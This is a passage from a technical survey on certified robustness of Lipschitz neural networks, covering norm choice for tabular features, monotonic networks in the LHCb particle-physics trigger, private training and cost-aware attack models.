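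Certified networks make many errors even though the classes are well separated, possibly because they generalize poorly. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and that dropout narrowed those gaps. This fits Prach and Lampert's finding, described in the previous section, that the amount of training data limits certified accuracy.

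Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, adds a geometric explanation for ℓ2. ReLU and MaxMin networks are piecewise linear, so the points where the margin is just large enough for a certificate form a surface with flat faces. But the points at Euclidean distance ε from a sharp corner of the decision boundary form a rounded surface. The certificate therefore fails for some robust points near the corner.

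Leino illustrates this with a corner where d perpendicular faces meet and a cube of side ε opposite it. If the score's level surfaces run parallel to the faces, the network can't certify any point inside the cube, although only the points within ε of the corner are too close to the boundary to certify. Those points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. A larger network can use more flat faces to approximate the rounded surface formed by points at distance ε from the corner. The problem is specific to norms with rounded balls. In ℓ∞, the points at a fixed distance from a piecewise linear boundary also form a surface with flat faces.

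A weakness of the separation argument is that it concerns only distances between images in the dataset, whereas a certificate covers all the images around each one. People may label some of those surrounding images differently, even if none of these are in the dataset.

The human studies show that half the distance between classes is too large to be a safe radius. For handwritten digits, the table gives this limit as 0.37, yet people gave a new label to about a fifth of the automatically generated examples at a radius of 0.3. That is also the usual ℓ∞ radius for certified digit classifiers, and three times the attack radius that Yang and colleagues consider. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.106, but in the study by Sharif and colleagues, changes of size 0.1 could reduce people's accuracy from 91% to 36%.

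Even a radius of 8/255 seems too large for some CIFAR-10 images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on the attacked images that their best network misclassified, and people also failed to classify many of them. These images are an unusual sample, because a very robust network had already misclassified them, and an attack can make an image unrecognisable without turning it into an image of another class. But the result limits the argument from human vision, because people are not perfectly robust at this radius either.

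The evidence for the common ℓ2 radii is less direct, because Yang and colleagues measured only ℓ∞ distances. An ℓ2 distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance, so CIFAR-10 training images of different classes must be at least 0.212 apart in ℓ2. This guarantees room for a radius of half that, 0.106, which is less than the common radius of 36/255 (0.141). The true ℓ2 separation is probably much larger, because it would equal 0.212 only if two photographs from different classes differed in a single colour value. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 is also visually tiny.

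If a change is too small to alter what an image shows, a classifier that changes its answer is wrong about at least one of the two images. A classifier that is always right must therefore be robust to such changes, but a robust classifier can still misclassify a shifted image or one whose meaning has changed.

Training for robustness in a pixel norm can also bring a network closer to human perception. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) reports how often people also see a resemblance between images that a network represents almost identically. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 96% for a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 1, compared with 0.2% for one given standard training. For VGG16, another architecture, the rate rose only to 39%.

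This result is consistent with the invariance attacks, which concern a network's final answer rather than its internal representation. Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit classifiers trained against ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 were more likely than an undefended network to keep their original answer when an altered digit led people to change theirs. The digits were altered by 0.3 or 0.4, well outside the training radius. A certificate at 0.1 would not detect such errors, so a developer has to test for them with altered images that people have labelled.

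## How a norm acquires meaning on tabular features

A column in a table has a name and usually a unit, and both stay the same from row to row. Someone who knows the data can therefore set a tolerance for each feature in advance, which is how far its value may move before the change matters. The tolerance might reflect the accuracy of the instrument, for example. If we scale every feature by its tolerance, we can convert a certified radius into how many degrees or kilopascals each value can move.

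### From tolerances to a radius

Suppose a classifier monitors a pump using three sensors with tolerances of 0.5 °C, 2 kPa and 0.1 L/s. In these raw units, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 covers the full flow tolerance, a fifth of the temperature tolerance and a twentieth of the pressure tolerance. If pressure were recorded in pascals, the same radius would cover a change of only 0.1 Pa.

Dividing each reading by its tolerance removes the units, so an error of 0.5 °C, 2 kPa or 0.1 L/s becomes a change of 1. A certified ℓ∞ radius of 1.5 then covers errors of up to 0.75 °C, 3 kPa and 0.15 L/s, even if all three occur together.

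The theory already allows for this, because Brau and colleagues define robustness and the Lipschitz condition for any distance between inputs. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) writes the general limit on a change δ as ‖Ωδ‖p ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, feature i can move by at most ε/Ωii, so a tolerance of ti corresponds to Ωii = 1/ti. The dual norm multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's tolerance. A smooth score is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the scaled ℓ∞ norm when Σ ti·|∂f/∂xi| is at most 1 everywhere.

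*Robust & Monotonic Neural Networks for Particle Physics & Beyond* (Williams, 2023) describes physicists who set a limit for each feature before training and rescale the features so that the Lipschitz constant is 1. Rescaling can also handle a tolerance that varies with a feature's value. For example, if incomes are accurate to within 5%, the tolerance is 1,000 at an income of 20,000 and 10,000 at 200,000, but it is constant on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the logarithm of income by the logarithm of 1.05 makes a 5% rise count as 1. A radius of 2 then covers incomes from 9.3% below the original to 10.25% above it.

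### What each norm allows

The table shows which sensor errors a radius of 1.5 covers in each norm, after scaling by the tolerances.

| Norm | Only one sensor is wrong | All three are wrong by the same number of tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.75 °C, 3 kPa or 0.15 L/s | 0.75 °C, 3 kPa and 0.15 L/s |
| ℓ2 | 0.75 °C, 3 kPa or 0.15 L/s | 0.43 °C, 1.73 kPa and 0.087 L/s |
| ℓ1 | 0.75 °C, 3 kPa or 0.15 L/s | 0.25 °C, 1 kPa and 0.05 L/s |

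The ℓ∞ norm suits instruments that each have their own error limit, because any number of them can reach their limits at once. In ℓ2, a larger error in one sensor leaves less room for the others. With an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 tolerances, if the temperature is off by 1.2 and the flow is exact, the pressure can be off by at most 0.9. This radius does not cover full-tolerance errors in all three sensors, because their combined ℓ2 length is √3, or about 1.73.

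The ℓ1 norm suits cases where usually only one sensor is faulty. Its ball is the smallest convex set that contains every single-sensor error up to the radius. A score that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ1 changes by at most 1 for each tolerance of error in any one feature, however steep it is in the others. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) contrasts this with ℓ2, where a steeper slope in one feature leaves less room for slopes in the others. A slope of 0.8 in temperature leaves at most 0.6 for pressure in ℓ2 and 0.2 in ℓ∞, but the full 1 in ℓ1. The paper's networks, whose score never falls as chosen features rise, need this independence. However, full-tolerance errors in all three sensors can move a score with the ℓ1 limit by 3, compared with 1.73 under an ℓ2 limit and 1 under an ℓ∞ limit.

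### Correlated errors

Random errors in different features are often correlated. Suppose two sensors share a power supply, and their errors each have a standard deviation of one tolerance and a correlation of 0.8. The two errors then usually have the same sign, so (1, 1) is more likely than (1, −1), but both have the same ℓ2 length, 1.41.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the correlation. For a change δ and a covariance matrix Σ, it is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which gives 1.05 for (1, 1) and 3.16 for (1, −1). Whitening the data gives the same numbers. To whiten the data, we rotate the coordinates so that the errors are uncorrelated, then divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is 1.34 along (1, 1) and 0.45 along (1, −1). After whitening, the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary ℓ2 distance, so any ℓ2 certificate applies.

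If the errors follow a normal distribution, the radius also corresponds to a probability. A certified Mahalanobis radius of 2.45 covers 95% of the errors of two sensors. With three sensors, the same coverage requires a radius of 2.80.

Erdemir and colleagues use the covariance of the data instead of that of measurement errors, so their Mahalanobis distance compares a change with the way records usually vary. For example, older loan applicants tend to have more dependents. They tested certificates on 1,000 spam accounts from a social network, using a 31-feature detector. When the detector was trained against ordinary ℓ2 changes, they certified 34.7% of the accounts with the ℓ2 norm and 80.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. They interpret this as better certification, but the two figures cover different sets of changes, and the higher one is more useful only if real attacks follow the correlations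 in the data.

### Why rescaling pixels does not help

A pixel value also has a physical meaning, light intensity, and camera noise gives it a tolerance. But how much a pixel can change while the object stays recognisable depends on what the pixel shows, which may be a cat's eye in one photograph and a wall in the next. A norm with a small tolerance at the eyes, where people notice changes easily, would fit that one photograph, but if the cat moved, the small tolerance would apply to the background.

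Averaging tolerances over many photographs does not help if objects can appear anywhere, because every pixel then has the same average tolerance, and dividing by it only multiplies the original norm by a constant. Whitening can account for the similarity of neighbouring pixels, but it still applies one matrix to every image.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) observes that tabular features, unlike pixels, are not interchangeable. This distinction has exceptions. A camera fixed above a production line may always show the same part of a product at the same pixel, so a separate tolerance for each pixel could make sense. A tabular column may also lack a fixed meaning. For example, the "result" column of a laboratory table may hold glucose in one row and sodium in the next, and no single tolerance suits both.

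### Scales that are not tolerances

Developers usually standardize a feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation in the training data. The standard deviation measures how much records differ from one another, which may have little to do with how accurate each value is. Suppose the pump's readings have standard deviations of 10 °C, 4 kPa and 0.5 L/s. A standardized ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 then covers 1 °C, 0.4 kPa and 0.05 L/s, which is twice the tolerance for temperature but only a fifth of the tolerance for pressure and half the tolerance for flow.

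Extreme values make this worse. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) mentions income in loan applications as a feature that may be skewed. Suppose 999 applicants have an average income of 40,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000. One more applicant with an income of 10 million raises the standard deviation to about 315,000. A standardized radius of 0.1 now corresponds to about 31,500 instead of 2,000, although the other incomes are as accurate as before. Scaling the column to between 0 and 1 has a similar problem, because the scale depends only on the smallest and largest values.

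Another approach sets each feature's scale by how strongly the feature correlates with the label, but researchers disagree about whether a stronger correlation should allow smaller or larger changes. Ballet and colleagues consider a loan applicant who gives false information. They assume that an expert would check the most important features most closely, so their norm gives more weight to changes in those features. Erdemir and colleagues instead allow larger changes in features that correlate more strongly with the label. If income has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and the number of pets has a correlation of 0.1, the first method lets the number of pets move five times as far as income, in scaled units, and the second does the reverse. Neither correlation measures how accurate the recorded value is.

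### Categories

Neural networks need numerical inputs, so developers often use one-hot encoding for categories. A column such as marital status becomes one column per category, with a 1 for the record's category and 0 for the rest. Changing "single" to "married" turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the change has size 1 in ℓ∞, √2 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1.

As with a yes-or-no column, a certificate with a smaller radius covers no change of category, only impossible mixtures such as 0.7 single and 0.3 married. But an ℓ∞ certificate with a radius of at least 1 covers every possible change in every categorical feature at once.

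Attacks show the same effect. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) attacked models trained on the Adult census data, using 6,513 test records. Two attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 never changed anyone's race, sex or marital status, because the limit keeps the column for the original category at 0.7 or above and the others at 0.3 or below. DeepFool, which has no fixed limit, changed race in 10% of the records and marital status in 17% against a neural network. He and colleagues conclude that the limited attacks left these features alone because they could not change them, not because they were designed to avoid them.

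Numbering the categories instead creates a false order. If single is 1, married is 2 and divorced is 3, then divorced is twice as far from single as married is. Numbers can work for categories with a natural order, such as the severity of a disease, although someone still has to decide how large each step is. Some researchers leave out features whose categories have no natural order. Erdemir and colleagues did this with a German credit dataset and kept 12 of its 20 features, so their robustness results for that dataset do not cover changes in the other eight.

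Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, limit numerical changes by an ℓ2 radius and categorical changes by the number of features that may change. Their version of randomized smoothing also changes categories at random and finds the worst combination of changes within both limits. Certifying the two parts separately would not be enough, because each certificate would hold only if the other part stayed fixed. A numerical change and a categorical change might each leave the prediction intact but reverse it together.

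In a test of the method on the Adult data, a linear classifier still had certified accuracy above 30% at a radius of 1.9 when no category could change. When two categorical features could change, the method could not certify any record beyond a radius of 0.75. These radii are in standard deviations, so they do not translate directly into tolerances.

With a Lipschitz network, we can instead check every category. He et al. use a version of the Adult data with eight categorical features and 98 categories in total, so each record has 90 variants that differ in one categorical feature. If the network predicts the same class for the original and all 90 variants, we can compute a certified radius for the numerical features of each of these 91 records. The prediction then stays the same under any numerical change within the smallest of these radii, even if one category also changes. Allowing two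 category changes adds at most about 3,500 variants, but the number grows quickly with further changes.

### Impossible changes and changes that matter

Some features, such as date of birth, cannot change in the situation the user cares about. A certificate that covers changes to them is valid but stricter than necessary, and it may reduce accuracy or the radius for other features. Setting a feature's tolerance to zero excludes changes to it from the certificate. Erdemir and colleagues took this approach in adversarial training for malware detection. The attacks they studied add bytes to a program without altering its main function, which affects only three groups of the 2,381 features. One version of their training therefore allowed changes only in those groups.

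Other features can change only together. The COMPAS data, used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, contain both age and age group. In one of the adversarial records that He and colleagues examined, the age fell from 80 to 18 but the age group remained "greater than 45". A norm does not distinguish this impossible record from a possible one.

A norm can also make a small real change look large. When a birthday moves someone into the next age group, the age changes by a year but two one-hot columns change by 1, which puts the new record outside any ℓ∞ radius below 1. Computing the age group from the exact age inside the model would rule out records where the two disagree. But the group changes abruptly at a particular age, so a score that depends on it would have no finite Lipschitz constant. Dropping the age group and keeping the exact age avoids both problems.

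Ratios cause a similar problem. The spam data include the number of followers, the number of followed accounts, and the ratio between them. If an account has 100 followers and follows one account, following a second lowers the ratio from 100 to 50.

A certified radius may be too large even if every change it covers is possible. In a diabetes dataset, DeepFool changed a prediction from "no diabetes" to "diabetes" partly by raising a patient's glucose from 74 to 192 and body mass index from 30 to 60. He et al. consider the new body mass index unrealistic, but the glucose level is possible and indicates impaired glucose tolerance. A classifier that changes its prediction may therefore be correct, and a radius large enough to cover this change could be a fault, as with the altered digits in the previous section. Here, though, a doctor can see the problem from the values in the record before anyone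 trains a network.

### Separate Lipschitz constants for each feature

A single Lipschitz constant does not show which features the network is most sensitive to. *Multivariate Lipschitz Analysis of the Stability of Neural Networks* (Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues, 2022) calculates a bound for each feature or group of features by multiplying the allowed changes in all the others by a factor ε. Setting ε to 1 gives the ordinary constant, and as ε approaches zero, only the chosen features can change. For the earlier score 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2, the separate constants are 0.6 and 0.8, while the ordinary ℓ2 constant is 1. A chart called a Lipschitz star shows the constants for all the features.

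The experiments tested the method on networks that predict numbers, using three public datasets and flight times from the aerospace company Thales. They also compared two ways of making the networks less sensitive, spectral normalization and adversarial training. Each cell of the table gives the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant, followed by the average absolute error on test data.

| Prediction | Standard training | Spectral normalization | Adversarial training |
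|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.66 / 0.007 | 0.25 / 0.0066 | 0.37 / 0.0068 |
| Car fuel economy | 2.75 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.04 | 1.84 / 0.042 |
| Boston house prices | 18.56 / 2.45 | 8.06 / 2.96 | 16.50 / 2.35 |
| Flight time | 45.46 / 496 s | 16.62 / 479 s | 34.26 / 495 s |

Spectral normalization more than halved the constant in every case. The error fell slightly on three datasets but rose by about 21% for house prices.

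The flight-time network was most sensitive to the flight distance and the initial time estimate, followed by the longitudes of the two airports. The longitudes are hard to interpret as a source of error because airports do not move. A different longitude means a different airport, which would usually change the flight distance too. In the fuel-economy data, one of the two most sensitive features was a categorical one, the car's region of origin. Gupta and colleagues warn that small changes to unordered categories may be meaningless and suggest leaving such features out.

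Separate constants are also easier to compare when the features are scaled by their tolerances. Suppose the pump classifier's score changes by at most 0.4 per tolerance of temperature, 0.1 per tolerance of pressure and 0.2 per tolerance of flow, and the current score is 0.9 above the decision threshold. If all three sensors can be off by the same number of tolerances, these constants give a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The prediction also holds for some errors outside this radius. If the temperature is off by 0.5 °C (one tolerance), the pressure is off by 8 kPa (four tolerances) and the flow is exact, the score falls by at most 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

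## Lipschitz guarantees on tabular data in use

Since 2022, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider has used Lipschitz networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. Each row of its data is a possible particle decay, and each column is a measured quantity such as momentum or distance. The networks use the ℓ1 norm, rather than the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm usual for images, because the physicists wanted to limit the effect of each column separately.

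### The LHCb trigger

The LHCb experiment studies particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. Its detector reads out about 30 million proton crossings per second, far more data than anyone could store, so software called the trigger chooses what to keep. The first stage keeps about a million crossings per second, and the second keeps about 100,000. LHCb discards the rest permanently, so nobody can correct the trigger's mistakes later.

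Beauty particles typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, so the trigger looks for groups of tracks that meet away from the collision point. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, describe a first-stage classifier with four features for each pair of tracks:

- the sum of the two transverse momenta (the momentum at right angles to the beam)
- the smaller of the two tracks' impact-parameter χ², which is large when a track is unlikely to have started at the collision point
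- the quality of the fit that places both tracks at a common point
- the distance from the collision to that point, relative to the measurement's resolution

Other pairs can look like decays because of measurement errors, particles that hit the detector's material, or tracks the software reconstructed for particles that never existed.

The classifier learns from simulated collisions, which do not exactly match the real detector's data, and the detector's calibration and resolution can vary during data-taking. If the score were very steep near the acceptance threshold, a small drift in calibration could change which decays LHCb keeps. A Lipschitz bound limits how far such a drift can move the score. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) write in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* that the bound also makes it easier to estimate how much the trigger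 adds to the uncertainty of later measurements.

The physicists also wanted to keep unusual events. In a simplified version of the problem with two features, Kitouni and colleagues found that an ordinary network rejected pairs that met very far from the collision, because background is more common than real decays at extreme distances. The trigger's efficiency, the share of real decays it keeps, therefore fell for long-lived particles, which are often the most interesting and could include unknown particles. To fix this, the physicists made the classifier monotonic, so that its score never falls when momentum or displacement rises and the other features stay fixed.

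LHCb's earlier triggers used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Trees can be monotonic too, but their decision boundaries have steps, so efficiency can jump at particular momenta, which complicates later analysis. The monotonic Lipschitz network had a smooth boundary and ran four times faster than the tree-based baseline, though its overall efficiency was a few per cent lower than the unconstrained network's. LHCb chose it to replace the trees for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022.

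### Making a Lipschitz network monotonic

The construction starts with a network g whose Lipschitz constant is at most λ for the ℓ1 norm on its input. The dual norm is ℓ∞, so every partial derivative of g lies between −λ and λ. The monotonic network is

f(x) = g(x) + λ·Σxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the features in which the score must not fall. In each of these features, the slope of f is the slope of g plus λ, which lies between 0 and 2λ. To make the score non-increasing in a feature, we subtract the term instead. The guarantee holds everywhere, including in regions with no training data.

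Kitouni and colleagues bound g by limiting the absolute column sums of each weight matrix. With m layers, the limit per layer is λ^(1/m), so the limits multiply to λ. Their default trigger network has three layers and λ = 2, which gives a limit of 1.26 per layer. They rescale only the columns that exceed the limit, which worked better in training than rescaling the whole matrix.

The model uses GroupSort because g often needs the steepest slope it is allowed. Williams points out that a monotonic classifier needs flat regions wherever one class dominates. For f to be flat in the monotonic features, g must have a slope of exactly −λ in each of them, which would be hard to achieve with an activation that attenuates the gradient.

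### Why the construction needs ℓ1

Suppose f must be monotonic in two features. With the ℓ1 norm on the input, the possible gradients of g fill a square that runs from −λ to λ in each direction. Adding λ to both slopes shifts this square to run from 0 to 2λ. The slope in one feature then places no limit on the slope in the other, and f can be flat in both.

With the ℓ2 norm, the possible gradients of g fill a disc of radius λ. After the same shift, no slope in the disc is negative, so f is still monotonic. But the disc excludes the corners of the square, including the point where both slopes are zero, which is √2·λ from the disc's centre. Nolte and colleagues say that the ℓ2 constraint excludes important gradients. If the two slopes are equal, both must be at least 0.29λ.

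Changing the constants does not help. Let R be the Lipschitz bound on g, s the slope we add, and k the number of monotonic features. R must be at most s to guarantee that no slope of f is negative. But f can be flat only if g has a slope of −s in all k features, which gives a gradient of Euclidean length s√k. R would then have to be at least s√k, which exceeds s when k is 2 or more. The ℓ∞ norm is more restrictive, because R would have to be at least sk.

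| Norm on the input | Bound R needed for f to be flat | Smallest equal slopes, 2 monotonic features | Smallest equal slopes, 7 monotonic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | s | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | s√k | 0.29λ | 0.62λ |
| ℓ∞ | sk | 0.50λ | 0.86λ |

The last two columns assume R = s = λ. With seven monotonic features, an ℓ∞ version of f would have to rise almost as steeply as the added linear term everywhere along the diagonal.

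### How much error the trigger's bound allows

The second stage of the trigger contains two larger networks, called topological triggers. One examines pairs of tracks using nine features, and the other examines groups of three using 17. Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, give the networks' Lipschitz bounds as 1.75 and 2.0. They chose these values to keep efficiency high while preventing errors within the detector's resolution from changing the scores by a large amount.

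Each feature's scale depends mainly on its units. Momenta are in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and most of the χ² features are on a natural logarithmic scale, so a change of 1 GeV counts as much as multiplying one of these χ² values by about 2.72. This is rougher than dividing every feature by its own tolerance.

Suppose a pair's score is 0.7 above the threshold. With λ = 1.75, the slope of f can reach 3.5 in a monotonic feature, so the certified ℓ1 radius is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. This covers an error of 0.2 GeV in the smaller momentum if nothing else changes. But the smaller momentum is also part of the momentum sum, so if the detector underestimates it by 0.1 GeV, both features fall by 0.1 and the score can fall by the full 0.7. When one physical error affects several features, the radius has to cover the total size of their changes.

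Converting to ℓ∞ causes the same problem. An ℓ1 constant of λ guarantees only an ℓ∞ constant of dλ for d features, so the bound for the pair network's g is 9 × 1.75 = 15.75. For f it is 22.75, because the slope limit doubles in the four monotonic features. The certified ℓ∞ radius is then 0.031, which corresponds to errors of 31 MeV in every momentum and about 3% in every χ² on the logarithmic scale.

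Monotonicity can give a better ℓ∞ certificate. If every feature can be off by up to ε, the worst case for a monotonic feature is a drop of ε. So we can lower the four monotonic features by ε, evaluate the network once, and subtract 5 × 1.75 × ε for the other five. The prediction is safe if the result is still above the threshold. This certificate uses the network's actual response to the monotonic features, which may be much less steep than the bound allows.

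### Results from Run 3

Schulte and colleagues report that the Run 2 trees had a total efficiency of about 80% across various decays. In simulations, the new trigger's efficiency was also around 80% for beauty particles with high transverse momentum, even at half the planned output rate. We can't tell from these two figures which method is better, because Run 3 has about five times the collision intensity and the simulations used different decays.

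Delaney and colleagues found that, on a simulated decay that was not in the training data, the monotonic network kept more particles with very long flight distances than an unconstrained network did and performed similarly elsewhere. Its efficiency still dropped slightly at the largest distances, because only some features are monotonic and the others can look more like background there.

This became a larger problem in Run 3, when the average number of visible collisions per crossing rose to 5.3, from 1.1 in the earlier runs. Software can then combine tracks from different collisions into one apparent decay with a falsely long lifetime. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, found that for each picosecond of lifetime above 4 picoseconds, efficiency fell by about 2.5 percentage points for the pair network and 2.2 points for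 groups of three tracks.

The monotonicity guarantee does not rule this out, because lifetime is not one of the network's inputs and several input features change together as it increases. Albrecht and colleagues reduced the effect by penalizing unwanted dependence between score and lifetime during training. The better of two penalties lowered the decline per picosecond to 1.1 points for pairs and 0.7 for groups of three, though the second figure is uncertain. The trigger required monotonicity in some of its features only from 2022 to 2024.

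Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of the Lipschitz bound itself in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*. They built two small networks for the first stage of the trigger, one that recognises muons from five features and another that recognises electrons from six. Both use the layer limits from the universality theorem of Anil and colleagues, with ℓ1 on the input and ℓ∞ in the hidden layers. The networks have been running stably in the trigger, although the published results come from simulation.

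For comparison, Casais Vidal and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with bounds so loose that they had no practical effect. They then distorted the simulated detector and held the share of misidentified background particles constant. The older method applies a threshold to a single feature.

| Efficiency under a large distortion | Lipschitz network | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|
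| Muons, two detector stations each displaced by 20 mm in opposite directions | 83% | 75% |
| Electrons, energy deposits 30% wider | 81% | 76% |

Without distortion, the two kinds of network performed identically, and small distortions barely affected either. The older muon method was much more sensitive to distortion, falling from 75% to 49% at a displacement of 10 mm. The physicists do not expect displacements as large as 20 mm during data-taking, so the bound's measured advantage applies only outside normal operation. A tighter bound would have given more protection but reduced performance on the undistorted detector.

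These networks do not use tolerances either. Casais Vidal and colleagues scale each feature by the range that contains most of its values, then choose the smallest Lipschitz constant that keeps the best classification performance. The bound is mathematically valid, but its size depends on classification performance as well as on what the instruments can measure. The LHCb papers also report efficiencies rather than certified radii, so they do not show how many decisions a given measurement error could reverse.

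### Social and medical tables

Nolte and colleagues tested the same architecture on public datasets where some features should affect the prediction in a known direction. In the loan data, for example, the predicted risk of default must not rise with income or fall with the number of past bankruptcies. They compared the architecture with two other monotonic methods. One trains an ordinary network with a penalty for slopes of the wrong sign, then uses a solver to prove that the network is monotonic. The other, COMET, uses a solver to find violations and corrects the predictions.

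| Dataset and measure | Best baseline | Monotonic Lipschitz network | Parameters, baseline / Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending, accuracy | 68.8% | 69.3% | 23,112 / 37 |
| Loan default, accuracy | 65.2% | 65.4% | 8,502 / 753 |
| Chest X-ray, accuracy | 66.3% | 70.0% | 12,792 / 1,043 |
| Heart disease, accuracy | 86% | 89.6% | not given |
| Blog comments, error (lower is better) | 0.158 | 0.160 | 8,492 / 2,225 |
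| Car fuel economy, error (lower is better) | 8.81 | 7.58 | not given |

On the blog data, a smaller version with selected features and only 177 parameters reduced the error to 0.155. The heart disease and fuel economy results have wide, overlapping uncertainties. The strongest finding is that very small networks can match much larger monotonic ones. The table includes no boosted trees for comparison, and its results are for accuracy on unaltered records rather than certified accuracy.

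Monotonicity is itself a guarantee for these tables, and it holds for changes of any size. If the loan model predicts low risk, raising the applicant's income while the other features stay the same cannot change the prediction to high risk. In images, raising or lowering a pixel's value is seldom a change that should always favour one class.

The chest X-ray model combines image and tabular data. An ordinary image network, ResNet-18, turns the X-ray into a list of features, which the monotonic network receives along with four tabular features. The monotonic network's Lipschitz bound covers changes to the tabular features but not changes to pixels, because ResNet-18 has no Lipschitz constraint.

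### Private training

Lipschitz bounds can also protect the privacy of people whose records are in a training set. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can affect the trained model. The standard method, DP-SGD, computes the gradient for each record, shortens any gradient above a chosen length and adds random noise. Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (*DP-SGD without Clipping*, 2023) instead build networks whose gradients with respect to the weights have a known maximum length, so they can set the amount of noise without shortening each record's gradient.

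The tests covered nine tabular datasets and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 50 for random guessing and 100 for perfect ranking. The new method did better on two datasets, tied on one and did worse on six. The largest gain was from 66.8 to 75.1 on a yeast dataset with 1,187 records, and the largest loss was from 90.0 to 82.2 on a marketing dataset. Four of the six losses were below one point.

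This method uses ℓ2 constraints, and its gradient limit depends on the Euclidean size of the input. A few rows with extreme values can therefore force the developer to add more noise or shrink those rows first. The same networks can provide robustness certificates, but Béthune and colleagues show certified accuracy only for CIFAR-10, so their tabular results cover privacy and accuracy but not certified radii.

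### Attackers with a budget

An attacker trying to get past a fraud detector does not need to make small or invisible changes. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a $200 payment sent from an Android phone. Asking whether a switch to an iPhone would be imperceptible makes little sense, but the switch costs money. The paper therefore limits attacks by cost, which can differ between features and between increasing and decreasing the same feature.

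Attacks also differ in value. A fraudster may spend more to get a $2,000 payment approved than a $200 one, so Kireev and colleagues define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost. In their experiments, defences that assumed the same cost limit for every record could make a model less robust against attackers who cared about profit. Defences that adjusted the limit to the possible gain worked against both these attackers and those with a fixed cost limit.

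Their criticism applies to plain norms, but the costs in their experiments add up across features, much like a weighted ℓ1 norm. For training, they approximate the set of affordable attacks with a weighted ℓ1 ball that contains it. A Lipschitz network could use the same weights to give a certificate in dollars.

Suppose changing the device costs at least $20 and changing the email domain costs at least $4. A change of category has ℓ1 size 2 in one-hot encoding, so we multiply the device columns by 10 and the email columns by 2 to give the two changes sizes 20 and 4. If the score is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ1 on these scaled columns and a payment scores 15 above the fraud threshold, no attack that costs less than $15 can get it approved. The certificate therefore covers a change of email domain but not a change of device. It also does not rule out a profitable attack when the fraudster could gain $200.

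A large radius is less likely to be a fault on tabular data than on images. Erasing part of a digit can change which digit it is, but a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent if the thief buys another phone. Kireev and colleagues therefore count any feasible, affordable change that evades the detector as an attack, even if the new record does not resemble the old one.

### Constraints between features

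Some combinations of feature values are impossible or would reveal an attack. For instance, a loan's monthly payment must be consistent with its amount, interest rate and term. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 models on five datasets with such constraints. Its attack, taken from *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), combines gradient steps with a genetic search for changes that satisfy the constraints. The attack still limits the ℓ2 size of the change.

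The table shows accuracy before and during the attack for one architecture, TabTransformer.

| Dataset | Features | Standard training, clean / attacked | Adversarial training, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 95.3% / 95.3% | 95.3% / 95.3% |
| Loan applications | 28 | 69.5% / 7.9% | 73.9% / 70.3% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 95.0% / 94.0% | 95.0% / 95.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 93.6% / 8.9% | 93.9% / 56.7% |
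| Intensive-care survival | 186 | 75.5% / 45.9% | 77.3% / 65.1% |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness here. Without adversarial training, the phishing model was almost as accurate as the malware model on clean data but failed on most attacked records. Having few features does not guarantee robustness either, since the loan data have the fewest and the loan model was not robust.

Simonetto and colleagues also found that attacks ignoring the constraints are a poor guide to robustness. Among models with standard training, accuracy under unconstrained attacks was unrelated to accuracy under constrained ones. An unconstrained attack may make a model look safer than it is by producing impossible records that the system would reject.

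A certified ball contains every record within the radius, including impossible ones, so the guarantee still holds when we add constraints on which records are possible. The certified radius may, however, be smaller than necessary.

### Certified decision trees

Boosted trees remain a strong alternative to neural networks on tabular data, and they can have certificates too. A tree's score jumps at each split, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, but we can calculate distances directly. Each leaf covers a box of feature values. For a single tree, the exact certified radius is the distance from the input to the nearest box with a different prediction, which is easy to calculate in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

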